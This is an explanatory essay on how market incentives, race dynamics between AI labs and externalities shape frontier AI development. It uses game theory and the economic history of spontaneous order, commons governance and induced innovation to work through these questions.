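# How economic incentives shape AI when no one is in charge

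## What it means for incentives to steer a technology

An incentive structure is the rewards and penalties that people and organisations face for each option open to them. Economists use the idea to explain outcomes that nobody planned, such as price wars and overfished seas. To say that incentives steer a technology is to claim that the speed and direction of its development depend largely on what its developers, funders and buyers each stand to gain, and less on what any of them would choose for the world if they could decide alone.

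A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of them warn about their own product while they hurry to improve it. In October 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest, filed to sell its shares to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, pointed out the oddity of asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could advance faster than safety.

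### The labs and those around them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Lawmakers need a sharper line. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, and it places extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. (The legal line stays put while the frontier moves, so unless the legislature updates it the statute will come to cover quite ordinary models.)

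The labs sell access to their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI also sells advertising, and it sells businesses "agents", programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic concentrated on business customers from the start, and most of its revenue depends on how much they use its models. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that the two have historically counted revenue differently.

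OpenAI's operating loss for that quarter was $10.9 billion, so its research depends on investors who expect much larger sales later. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh its stated mission against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the stock lower for that reason. The shares rose 17% on the first day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, but that hardly settles whether the legal form lowered the price, because nobody knows how investors would have valued an ordinary corporation with the same business.

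Suppliers constrain AI companies in a different way. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, depends on chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and warns in its filing that the big cloud companies sell competing models and could favour their own, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists long-term commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Three months of those payments would exceed half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic would still owe them if it sold less for a while, whether out of caution or for any other reason.

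Customers can leave, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026 after it fell behind. Staff can also leave or speak out, and SB 53, a California law, forbids labs from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. Governments can fine labs, but SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes during the third quarter. Any force the law has must therefore come mostly from the disclosures it requires.

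### Payoffs, selection and funding

Incentives can produce an outcome nobody chose in at least three ways, and people who argue about AI often slide from one to another.

The most familiar way incentives steer a technology is that decision-makers respond to payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this can happen in a race between AI companies. Suppose being first brings lasting advantages, such as customers who find it hard to switch, or early access to scarce chips and talent. One company trims its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected position and worsens its rivals', so they trim their safety work to catch up. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but the companies may end up in the same order as they started, all with riskier products.

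Selection, the process by which firms or practices that earn more grow and the others shrink, needs no such reasoning and happens whatever anyone intended. Suppose two labs start with equal revenue and never react to each other. One triples its revenue every year and the other doubles it. After three years the first has grown 27-fold and the second 8-fold, so the first has 77% of their combined sales and most of the industry works the way it does. Economists long ago worked out this argument for ordinary firms, and Friedrich Hayek made a similar one about customs and rules.

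There is some evidence of this among the labs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, passing OpenAI's, which had tripled to over $40 billion in a year. This is differential growth on a large scale, but it is poor evidence that the market weeds out caution, since Anthropic, which grew faster, advertises its caution. Selection by profit has also had little chance to work. OpenAI lost more than it earned in the third quarter, and investors were still putting in money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. For now, a lab's survival depends more on investors' expectations than on its earnings.

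Funding acts earlier than either of the other two routes, because it decides which research happens at all. In the theory economists call directed technical change, prices and market size determine which kinds of invention people pursue. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model at half the price of two others in its range, for high-volume chores such as invoice processing and data entry. Nobody at OpenAI has to find invoices more interesting than crop disease to build such a model, because companies process a great many invoices and will pay to have the work done for them. Funding's influence is the hardest of the three to observe, since a project that never found a backer leaves no product to compare.

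The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to change the result. New managers with different values could refuse to respond to a payoff, but under strong selection their company would then shrink and managers at other companies would take the lead. If the money had already gone elsewhere, the new managers would also have fewer projects to choose from.

### A game between two labs

The response to payoffs is the easiest of these to write down exactly. Suppose labs A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between careful and fast development. The numbers below stand for everything a lab cares about, including profit, reputation and its own exposure to an accident. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

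| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 for care and 2 for speed. A gets one more point by going fast whatever B does, so A goes fast. B faces the same choice and goes fast too. Each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this game a prisoner's dilemma. Speed is what they call a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other side does.

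A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. When both labs are fast, a lab that switched to careful would fall from 2 to 1, so neither gains by switching alone. When both are careful, either can rise from 3 to 4 by switching to fast. When one is careful and the other fast, the careful lab can rise from 1 to 2 by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore for both labs to be fast. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it isn't necessarily a good result.

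Lab A would go fast even if it were certain that lab B would be careful. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from being careful and 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, from going fast. Going fast is therefore better by exactly one point for every value of p.

Suppose the payoff for speeding up while a rival stays careful is 2.5 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. A head start might be worth less because customers are slow to switch or because the rival can catch up within months. A lab that abandons mutual care now drops from 3 to 2.5, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual speed is still one too, because a lab that turns careful on its own falls from 2 to 1. This game is called a stag hunt, after the parable of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

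In the stag hunt, a lab's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other lab is to hold back. Care is worth 1 + 2p, as before, and speed is now worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, so care is better when p is above two-thirds. Two labs that both prefer mutual care, and both know it, will still race if each gives the other only a 60% chance of holding back. Raising the 2.5 to 2.9 leaves the equilibria unchanged but raises the threshold to about 91%.

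In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument about states that might race to build artificial general intelligence, AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above, then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the winner may be unable to dominate the losers, and set the payoff for mutual racing at 1. Racing against a restrained rival now has the same payoff as restraint, so they conclude that racing no longer dominates. This tie supports their conclusion only weakly, because with those numbers any doubt about the rival's restraint still makes racing the better choice. Their better argument, which the matrix doesn't capture, is that a state that holds back makes its opponent less likely to race and so partly controls p. They also ask readers to put little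 weight on the numbers beyond their order.

### Different games, different remedies

In the prisoner's dilemma, pledges and inspections alone don't change the payoffs, so a lab that signed a pledge would still gain a point by breaking it. The payoffs have to change, and any penalty above 1 on fast labs is enough. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a fast lab gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while a careful lab gets 3 and 1, so each lab does better by being careful whether or not it trusts the other. In the stag hunt, each lab already wants to be careful if the other is, so reliable evidence about the other may be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction between verification, which supplies information about compliance, and enforcement, which lowers the payoff from cheating. Askell and colleagues add that every change that solves the prisoner's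 dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a good deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company bear more of the cost of its failures. On that view, AI differs from pharmaceuticals more in the institutions around it than in the technology itself.

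Repeated competition can partly replace a regulator. Suppose labs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. A lab that goes fast first gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so both stay careful if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if labs can see what their rivals do and there is no final round. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round.

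Real cases can be hard to classify. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, lists five conditions for a coordination failure that resists repair: several independent actors, harm from each to the others, speed (or its equivalent) as a dominant strategy, a shared preference for mutual restraint, and obstacles to enforcement. If any one is missing, the actors can escape the trap. The list is useful, but Dasdan counts bank runs as cases of dominance. They are stag hunts, because a depositor gains by withdrawing only if other depositors may withdraw. Dasdan also classifies AI governance as a case of dominance, which is doubtful too, because the classification depends on how large the reward for being first is. Askell and colleagues assume the reward is at least moderate, but acknowledge research which finds that latecomers often do better.

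### Harm that falls outside the table

A collective action problem arises when each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The prisoner's dilemma is one, and so is the stag hunt when trust is low. An externality, by contrast, is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who take no part in the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault. Buyers can punish a careless carmaker by shopping elsewhere, but a pedestrian in front of the car has no such option, so the company will spend too little on pedestrian safety unless the law makes it pay.

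The payoffs in the table cover only the labs. Suppose each fast lab also does 2 points of damage to the public. The labs' choices don't change, because the damage doesn't affect their payoffs. When they race, the labs lose 2 points between them (a total of 4 instead of 6), and the public loses another 4. An agreement might recover the labs' 2 points, but it would aim for the level of care that suits the labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from a lab's speed that the lab does not bear.

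Either of the two concepts can apply without the other. A price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it but benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law protects it. One lab's actions can also harm other labs. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. That kind of harm affects the labs' own payoffs, so it gives them a selfish reason to want careful rivals.

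### How far "no one is in charge" is true

Chief executives decide when to release a model, and legislatures pass laws. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, which is about as much control as anyone has over a company of that size. "No one is in charge" is therefore a claim about degree. It means that no single actor can change the course of the whole industry without losses too great for that actor to bear. Frontier AI, with a few labs and a known person at the head of each, lies somewhere between a state monopoly and a market of ten thousand wheat farms. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The people in charge of the firm made that decision, and it matches the prediction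 in the table.

It would count against the claim if a lab held back a profitable product for a year or more, kept its customers and funding, and no rival filled the gap. It would also count against it if labs with the same kinds of customers, suppliers and investors kept behaving very differently without the more careful ones shrinking, or if one government slowed its own companies and the rest of the world slowed as well. A two-week pause is weak evidence either way, because a lab loses little by it.

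The test of whether incentives steer a technology has to be set up in advance, because afterward almost any restraint can be explained as self-interest (the lab was protecting its brand) and almost any haste as compulsion. As a deliberate worst case, Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not find this assumption plausible, and they warn that it can be self-fulfilling, since executives who hear often enough that they have no choice may stop looking for alternatives.

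## Order and failure without a designer, 1767 to 1990

Philosophers described unplanned social outcomes long before economists had a theory of them. Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson* traces Friedrich Hayek's idea of "spontaneous order" to this remark. In Ferguson's examples, the first person to claim a field for himself and his heirs unknowingly laid the foundation of civil law. The first person to line up behind a leader unknowingly set an example of permanent subordination, which greedy and arrogant people would later exploit. Ferguson thus counted harmful accidents along with useful ones, while Hayek was more interested in the useful ones.

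Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), explained how self-interest can lead strangers to help each other. A person needs help from far more people than he could befriend, so he offers each of them something they want. The butcher and the baker provide dinner because it pays them. Such trade lets people specialise. Smith reckoned that ten workers who divided up the making of pins could make 48,000 a day, while an untrained man alone might not make twenty.

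The phrase "invisible hand" comes from Smith's discussion of restrictions on imports. A merchant who keeps his capital at home for safety, and puts it where it earns most, raises the country's income without meaning to. Smith wrote only that such a merchant "frequently" serves society better than if he had tried to. In the same book, he gave government the job of building public works that benefit everyone but could never repay a private builder. He also defended laws requiring owners to build party walls against fire, although he conceded that these laws restrict liberty.

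### What a price conveys

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which ship is sailing half empty this week or which machine is standing idle. A central planner could not collect it in time, and statistics would leave out the details that matter. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with the market for tin.

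Suppose tin costs $30 a kilo and a large mine floods. (These figures are illustrative; Hayek gives none.) At $30, buyers want more tin than sellers have, so sellers charge more and the price rises to $36. Switching to glass would cost a canning company $33 for each kilo of tin it saves, so it switches. A solder maker would lose $80 for every kilo it went without, so it keeps buying. A scrap dealer who can recover tin for $34 a kilo starts doing so. The canning company's extra orders make glass scarcer, and other users of glass face a similar choice.

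The canner needed to know only the price of tin and the cost of using glass. It would have done the same if the mine had been fine and somebody had discovered a new use for tin. The price reflects how scarce tin has become relative to other things, so users can respond correctly without knowing the cause, which Hayek thought very significant. He called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people economise on a material without anyone ordering them to, though he added that their adjustments are probably never perfect.

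The price also leaves out any harm that producers don't have to pay for. If a new mine opens in response to the shortage and poisons a river, and its owner owes the people downstream nothing, tin will be too cheap. Every user will then buy too much of it, because they all rely on the same price.

### Survival without calculation

Hayek's tin users understand their own business, but Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how much order would remain if firms understood nothing at all. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a few hours, the only travellers still moving will be on that road. They will look wise, although they chose it by luck, and an observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where they will be.

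The same reasoning applies to an industry. Suppose wages rise and every manager tells a researcher that he hasn't changed his staffing. Firms that happened to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The industry's average number of workers per machine falls, just as it would if every firm had calculated the most profitable response.

Alchian argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, and for that it has to be better only than its actual competitors, who may all be making little effort. Many readers took him to have shown something stronger, that only profit-maximising firms survive in the long run, and the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, summarises him that way. But he doubted that trial and error leads firms to the best possible policy, and compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to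 the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the pile. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins all day, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss was level with the loser again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. The economist Sidney Winter later added that a firm that succeeds by accident may not know what to repeat, and its rivals may not know what to copy.

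A firm that gives up some profit on principle can survive as long as it still makes a profit, even if it doesn't make the maximum. Suppose firms in an industry earn $15 on every $100 of sales, and one of them spends $5 of that on a safety measure its customers don't notice. It earns $10 and stays in business. If new competitors push the industry's profit down to $4, the firm loses $1 and has to drop the measure or close. Market power, meaning the ability to charge more than a competitive price, therefore lets a firm act on its principles, good or bad.

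Patient owners can keep such a firm going with lower profits, or for a time with none, but only if they keep control. If the principle depresses the share price, an outsider can buy the company cheaply, abandon the principle and keep the gain. Customers can also protect the principle by paying for it. If they will pay $6 extra for the $5 measure, the firm gives up no profit, and its rivals have a reason to adopt the measure too. This works only for qualities that customers value and can check.

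In Alchian's account of imitation, managers rarely know why a competitor succeeded, so they copy whatever successful firms have in common. A more hopeful possibility is therefore that a careful firm grows quickly for some unrelated reason and others copy its carefulness, at least until doing so becomes expensive.

### When profit and public benefit coincide

The survival of profitable firms is good for the public only if firms profit by benefiting the public. Economists later worked out conditions under which competitive markets achieve this. The conditions are that no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, buyers know what they are getting, courts enforce property rights and contracts, and everything people care about has a price, including risks and goods delivered in the future. When all these conditions hold, the market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody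 can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Such an outcome can still be grossly unequal, since a person with no money has no influence on prices.

*The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, distinguishes the "private net product" of an extra pound of investment, which is what it adds for the investor, from its "social net product", which is what it adds for everyone. Its author, Arthur Pigou, showed that, in simple conditions, national income is largest when the last pound invested has the same social net product in every use. If a pound adds £1.10 to national income in one industry and £1.04 in another, moving it from the second to the first adds six pence. Investors move money for private gain, so they equalise private returns, and they equalise social returns only where these match private ones.

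Private and social returns diverge when an investment has externalities. If a factory earns £110 on an investment of £100 but its smoke does £20 of damage to the neighbours' laundry, buildings and gardens, the owner makes £10 but society loses £10. A £20 tax would turn the owner's gain into the same £10 loss. Pigou also gave examples in which the investor receives too little of the benefit, such as lighthouses and scientific research, and suggested subsidies for these.

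Pigou excluded the harm that competition does to rival businesses. When a railway takes customers from a canal, the canal's owners lose money, but their customers gain at least as much from lower prices. He thought it was a mistake to make the railway pay for that loss. Similarly, when a lab's model loses value because a rival releases a better one, the loss comes from competition and is not a market failure to correct.

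In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) challenged Pigou's treatment of smoke, which other economists had adopted. If a factory and its neighbours can bargain at little cost, they may agree on the least costly remedy, whichever side has the legal right. Bargaining rarely costs little when thousands of people breathe the smoke, and it is impossible when some of those affected are not yet born.

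### Groups, pastures and fisheries

Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often won't organise to defend it, because each bears the full burden of their own effort and receives only a share of the benefit. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and would bring an industry $5 million. In an industry of four equal firms, each would gain $1.25 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone if it had to. With 500 equal firms, each would gain only $10,000, so none would pay for it alone. Large groups therefore need compulsion, as with taxes, or some benefit that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance for union members.

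Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, applied similar arithmetic to overuse. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture gains about +1, while all the herdsmen share the −1 from extra overgrazing. With ten herdsmen, he comes out about 0.9 ahead, so he adds the animal. The others do the same, and Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons brings ruin to all. But +1 and −1 cancel out, so the group loses nothing from the first animal. The group loses only if the damage exceeds the gain. If the extra animal does 3 units of damage, its owner still comes out 0.7 ahead, while the group loses 2.

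Hardin later limited his conclusion to commons that nobody manages. In Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that people who ignore the common interest in such a commons gain an advantage over the "angels" who respect it, and that some of the angels then give up and grab their share. This resembles the competition Alchian described, except that the herdsmen have no profit margin that would let them act on principle.

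In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described commons that had lasted. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade any villager to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule limited the herds and was easy to check, since everyone could see a neighbour's barn. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best spots. After some ten years of experiments, they agreed to list the usable spots, draw lots for them each September, and then move one spot along every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisher due at a good spot would arrive early and notice anyone who had taken it, so enforcement took little effort. At Bodrum, another Turkish port, the fishers agreed on no such limits, and boats kept arriving until fishing hardly paid.

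Ostrom found eight design principles that the durable cases tended to share. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, and most users can take part in changing them. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes. The government respects the users' right to organise. If the resource is part of a larger system, the local bodies fit inside larger ones. She did not claim these principles were strictly necessary, but her cases refute the idea that only private ownership or control from above can save users of a commons from ruin.

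By her own account, she studied only renewable resources with between 50 and 15,000 users, who could badly harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders. Hardin also thought the number of users matters. In Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that a "scale effect" limits shared management.

### How far the analogy fits AI

Hayek's account works well enough for the ordinary inputs of AI. When chips are scarce, the price of computing power rises, and companies with less valuable uses for it buy less without needing to know what caused the shortage. His defence of markets as a whole is harder to apply to AI. He wrote that only a competitive industry could serve as a test, and he described monopoly as a "halfway house" in which organised industries do the planning. Frontier AI, with only a handful of labs, is closer to that kind of monopoly than to the tin market in his example.

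Having few sellers may help safety in some ways. A lab with market power could afford to take more care than a wheat farmer could, and if Olson is right, a few labs can organise more easily than the billions of people an accident might harm, though they may organise for something else, such as weaker regulation. A monopolist also tends to sell less than a competitive industry would, which hurts buyers of tin but may be a benefit if each sale carries a risk that the price doesn't include. But labs competing for the lead have little reason to sell less, and, as OpenAI's losses show, they don't necessarily have the profits to pay for more care.

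Pigou's argument applies fully to catastrophic risk, which has no price, but his remedy does not. Suppose a lab runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so he would set the tax at that amount. Nobody knows the probability, though, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the right tax would be $10 billion. Making the lab pay after an accident avoids the need for an estimate, but a company worth $1.25 trillion can pay at most an eighth of the damage. Even if the company expected an accident to take everything it had, a 1 in 10,000 chance would amount to an expected loss of only $125 million a year.

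Hayek's case against central direction is also weaker for this kind of risk. His argument is about knowledge of particular times and places, and he accepted that chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. Whether a training method produces dangerous systems is partly a scientific question. But the labs have local knowledge that any regulator would need, such as what their unreleased models do in tests.

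Ostrom's principles suit things that labs share and can damage for one another, such as public trust. They are less useful for harm to people outside the industry, which she deliberately left out of her study. Monitoring labs is also harder, because a training run is much less visible than a boat fishing in the wrong place.

Irreversible harm would also remove the way markets and villages improve. In Alchian's example, unlucky travellers run out of petrol while the others drive on. The fishers of Alanya could try a bad rule for a season and then replace it. Both need survivors and another attempt. An AI accident that struck everyone at once, or that nobody could undo, would give careful firms no chance to replace careless ones. Labs can still learn from smaller failures, but only to the extent that they share causes with large ones.

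## How money came to be seen as directing invention, 1922 to 2020

Ostrom's fishers and Hayek's tin users mostly chose among existing techniques. The sociologists who first systematically studied where new techniques come from gave little weight to money. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). Ogburn attributed them to the stock of existing knowledge. Inventors combine earlier inventions, so a larger stock gives them more to combine. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), he compared the growth of this stock to compound interest.

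Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. The English scientist Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many of his results unpublished when he died in 1810, and later scientists rediscovered them without knowing of his work.

These cases are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable, which is why people who think full automation is inevitable still cite them. They are weaker evidence that an invention must appear once its ingredients exist, because we can't list the discoveries that people missed. Suppose each discovery within reach in some decade has one successful discoverer on average, and the discoverers work independently. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events, 26% of these discoveries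 would have two or more discoverers, 37% would have exactly one, and 37% would have none. About two in five of the discoveries people made would then be multiples, even though people missed more than a third of what they could have found.

Simultaneous invention also doesn't explain why people were working on the same problem. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which would have saved telegraph companies the cost of adding more wires. Existing knowledge of electricity made the telephone possible, but the telegraph business was a large part of why both men were working in that area.

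### Scarce inputs and large markets

The British economist John Hicks, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, people look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If wages rise and the price of machines stays the same, inventors will look for ways to save labour. The economist W. E. G. Salter later objected that a firm wants to cut its total costs and doesn't care which cost it cuts. A firm that spends $70 on labour and $30 on materials would rather save 10% on labour ($7) than 10% on materials ($3), but it would prefer a 30% saving on materials ($9) to either.

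Economists built formal models of induced innovation in the 1960s. In *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2001) reworked these models with newer tools and found a force they left out, which he called the market size effect. His *Directed Technical Change* (2002) set out the general theory. Inventors earn more from a technology if the goods it helps make are expensive (the price effect), which encourages inventions for scarce inputs. They also earn more if many people can use it (the market size effect), which encourages inventions for abundant inputs.

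If the number of skilled workers in an economy doubles and the number of unskilled workers stays the same, tools for skilled workers have twice as many potential users, which by itself doubles the profit from inventing them. But the goods that skilled workers make also become more plentiful and therefore cheaper, which reduces that profit. The size of the price drop depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of worker with the other. In the simplest version of the model, with existing technology held fixed, the price effect multiplies the profit, relative to that from tools for unskilled workers, by 2^(−1/σ). If σ is 2, that factor is 0.71, and the two effects together raise the relative profit by 41%. If σ is 0.5, the factor is 0.25, and the two effects together halve the relative profit. If σ is 1, they cancel out.

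When σ is below 1, inventors develop tools for the scarce unskilled workers, but the abundant skilled workers still benefit more. If every dentist needs an assistant and assistants are scarce, a tool that lets one assistant serve two dentists raises the demand for dentists. In Acemoglu's model, an increase in the relative supply of one group always leads to technology that favours it. If σ is high enough (above 2 in the simplest version), the technology favours the group so strongly that its relative pay rises even though its relative supply has grown. Acemoglu offered this as one reason why the pay of American graduates rose in the 1980s although there were more graduates.

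### Corn, energy and drugs

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gave the first careful measurement of how profit affects the spread of an invention. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each part of the United States, so the same invention arrived in different places at different times. For each state and district, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed:

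share after t years = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b is the speed of adoption, and a fixes the starting date. A district takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if b is 1, and 8.8 years if b is 0.5. AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn* gives R-squared values of 0.98 and above, so the curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation over time.

The close fit shows only that adoption followed an S-shape, which Griliches (1960) also found in the spread of combines and corn pickers. His evidence about incentives comes from comparing districts. Seed producers arrived first in districts where there was a lot of corn to plant and seed was cheap to develop and sell. Farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrids added more to their profits. But profit did not explain the original invention, because George Shull at the Carnegie Institution and Donald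 Jones at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station had worked out the breeding method on philanthropic and public money.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied inventions themselves, using US patents from 1970 to 1994. Energy prices rose steeply in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, so he could check whether patents for energy technologies followed them. To separate the effect of prices from that of scientific progress, he used patents' citations of earlier patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors each year. Both prices and knowledge had strong positive effects. In the long run, a 10% rise in energy prices raised the share of patents in these fields by about 3.5%. The increase was smaller when inventors had little useful knowledge to build on.

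Measuring the effect of market size is harder, because a good new drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies did not influence. Young and old people take different drugs, so as the baby boomers (the large generation born after the Second World War) reached middle age, the market grew for some kinds of drug and shrank for others. In the January 2004 draft, a 1% increase in the potential market for a category led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs in it. This result generally held after accounting for earlier trends and changes in the technology of drug research.

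That effect is surprisingly large. If a market grew by 10%, companies would launch about 50% more drugs for it, and the average new drug would have far fewer buyers. Using data from several countries, Pierre Dubois and three other economists found in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015) that the number of new drugs rose by only 0.23% for each 1% increase in expected market size. They counted only drugs with new active ingredients, which may explain some of the twentyfold gap but probably not all of it. It seems safe to conclude that larger markets attract more drug research, but a forecast of how much more could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

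All three studies also cover fields where the basic science already existed. They show that money shifts effort between kinds of corn, energy technology or medicine that researchers already know how to pursue. They provide much less evidence on whether money can produce an idea that nobody has had.

### When early luck decides

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when a technology improves as more people adopt it, rewards alone don't determine which technology people use. Even someone who knew everyone's costs and preferences could not predict the winner. In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

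Suppose one kind of customer values technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, another kind has the opposite values, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. While A and B have similar numbers of users, customers follow their own tastes. Once A is five users ahead, even customers who prefer B do better with A, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur called this lock-in, the persistence of an early choice because people would lose too much by switching.

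Until one technology is five customers ahead, each new customer moves the lead up or down by one at random, like a coin toss. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 25 customers on average. If the first customer prefers A, its chance rises to 60%, and if the first three do, it rises to 80%. The order in which a few customers happen to arrive therefore decides what everybody uses later. If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value, the order wouldn't matter and each technology would keep about half the market.

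In that example neither technology is better overall, but a market can also settle on the worse one. Suppose all customers are alike, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, and B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 with each user. The first customer chooses A, since 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone after that. When 20 people have adopted A, the next customer gets 30 from it, but would have gotten 64 from B if the first 20 had all chosen B.

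A government could have avoided this cheaply at the start. It could have paid the first customer 6 to choose B and the second customer 3, a total of 9 plus a little to break the tie, after which B would have been at least as good as A for everyone else. After 20 people have adopted A, it would have to pay the next customer 26, the one after that 23, and so on, for a total of 126. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the path once a market has locked in. However, his model leaves out the possibility that a company owns B. If that company foresaw how good B would become, it could pay the 9 itself by selling to its first customers at a loss.

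The best-known real example is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the standard layout of English keyboards, which typewriter makers adopted in the 1870s, won through the spread of touch typing. Once typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY, employers bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a good reason to learn the same layout. Converting machines was also much cheaper than retraining people. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who learned it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

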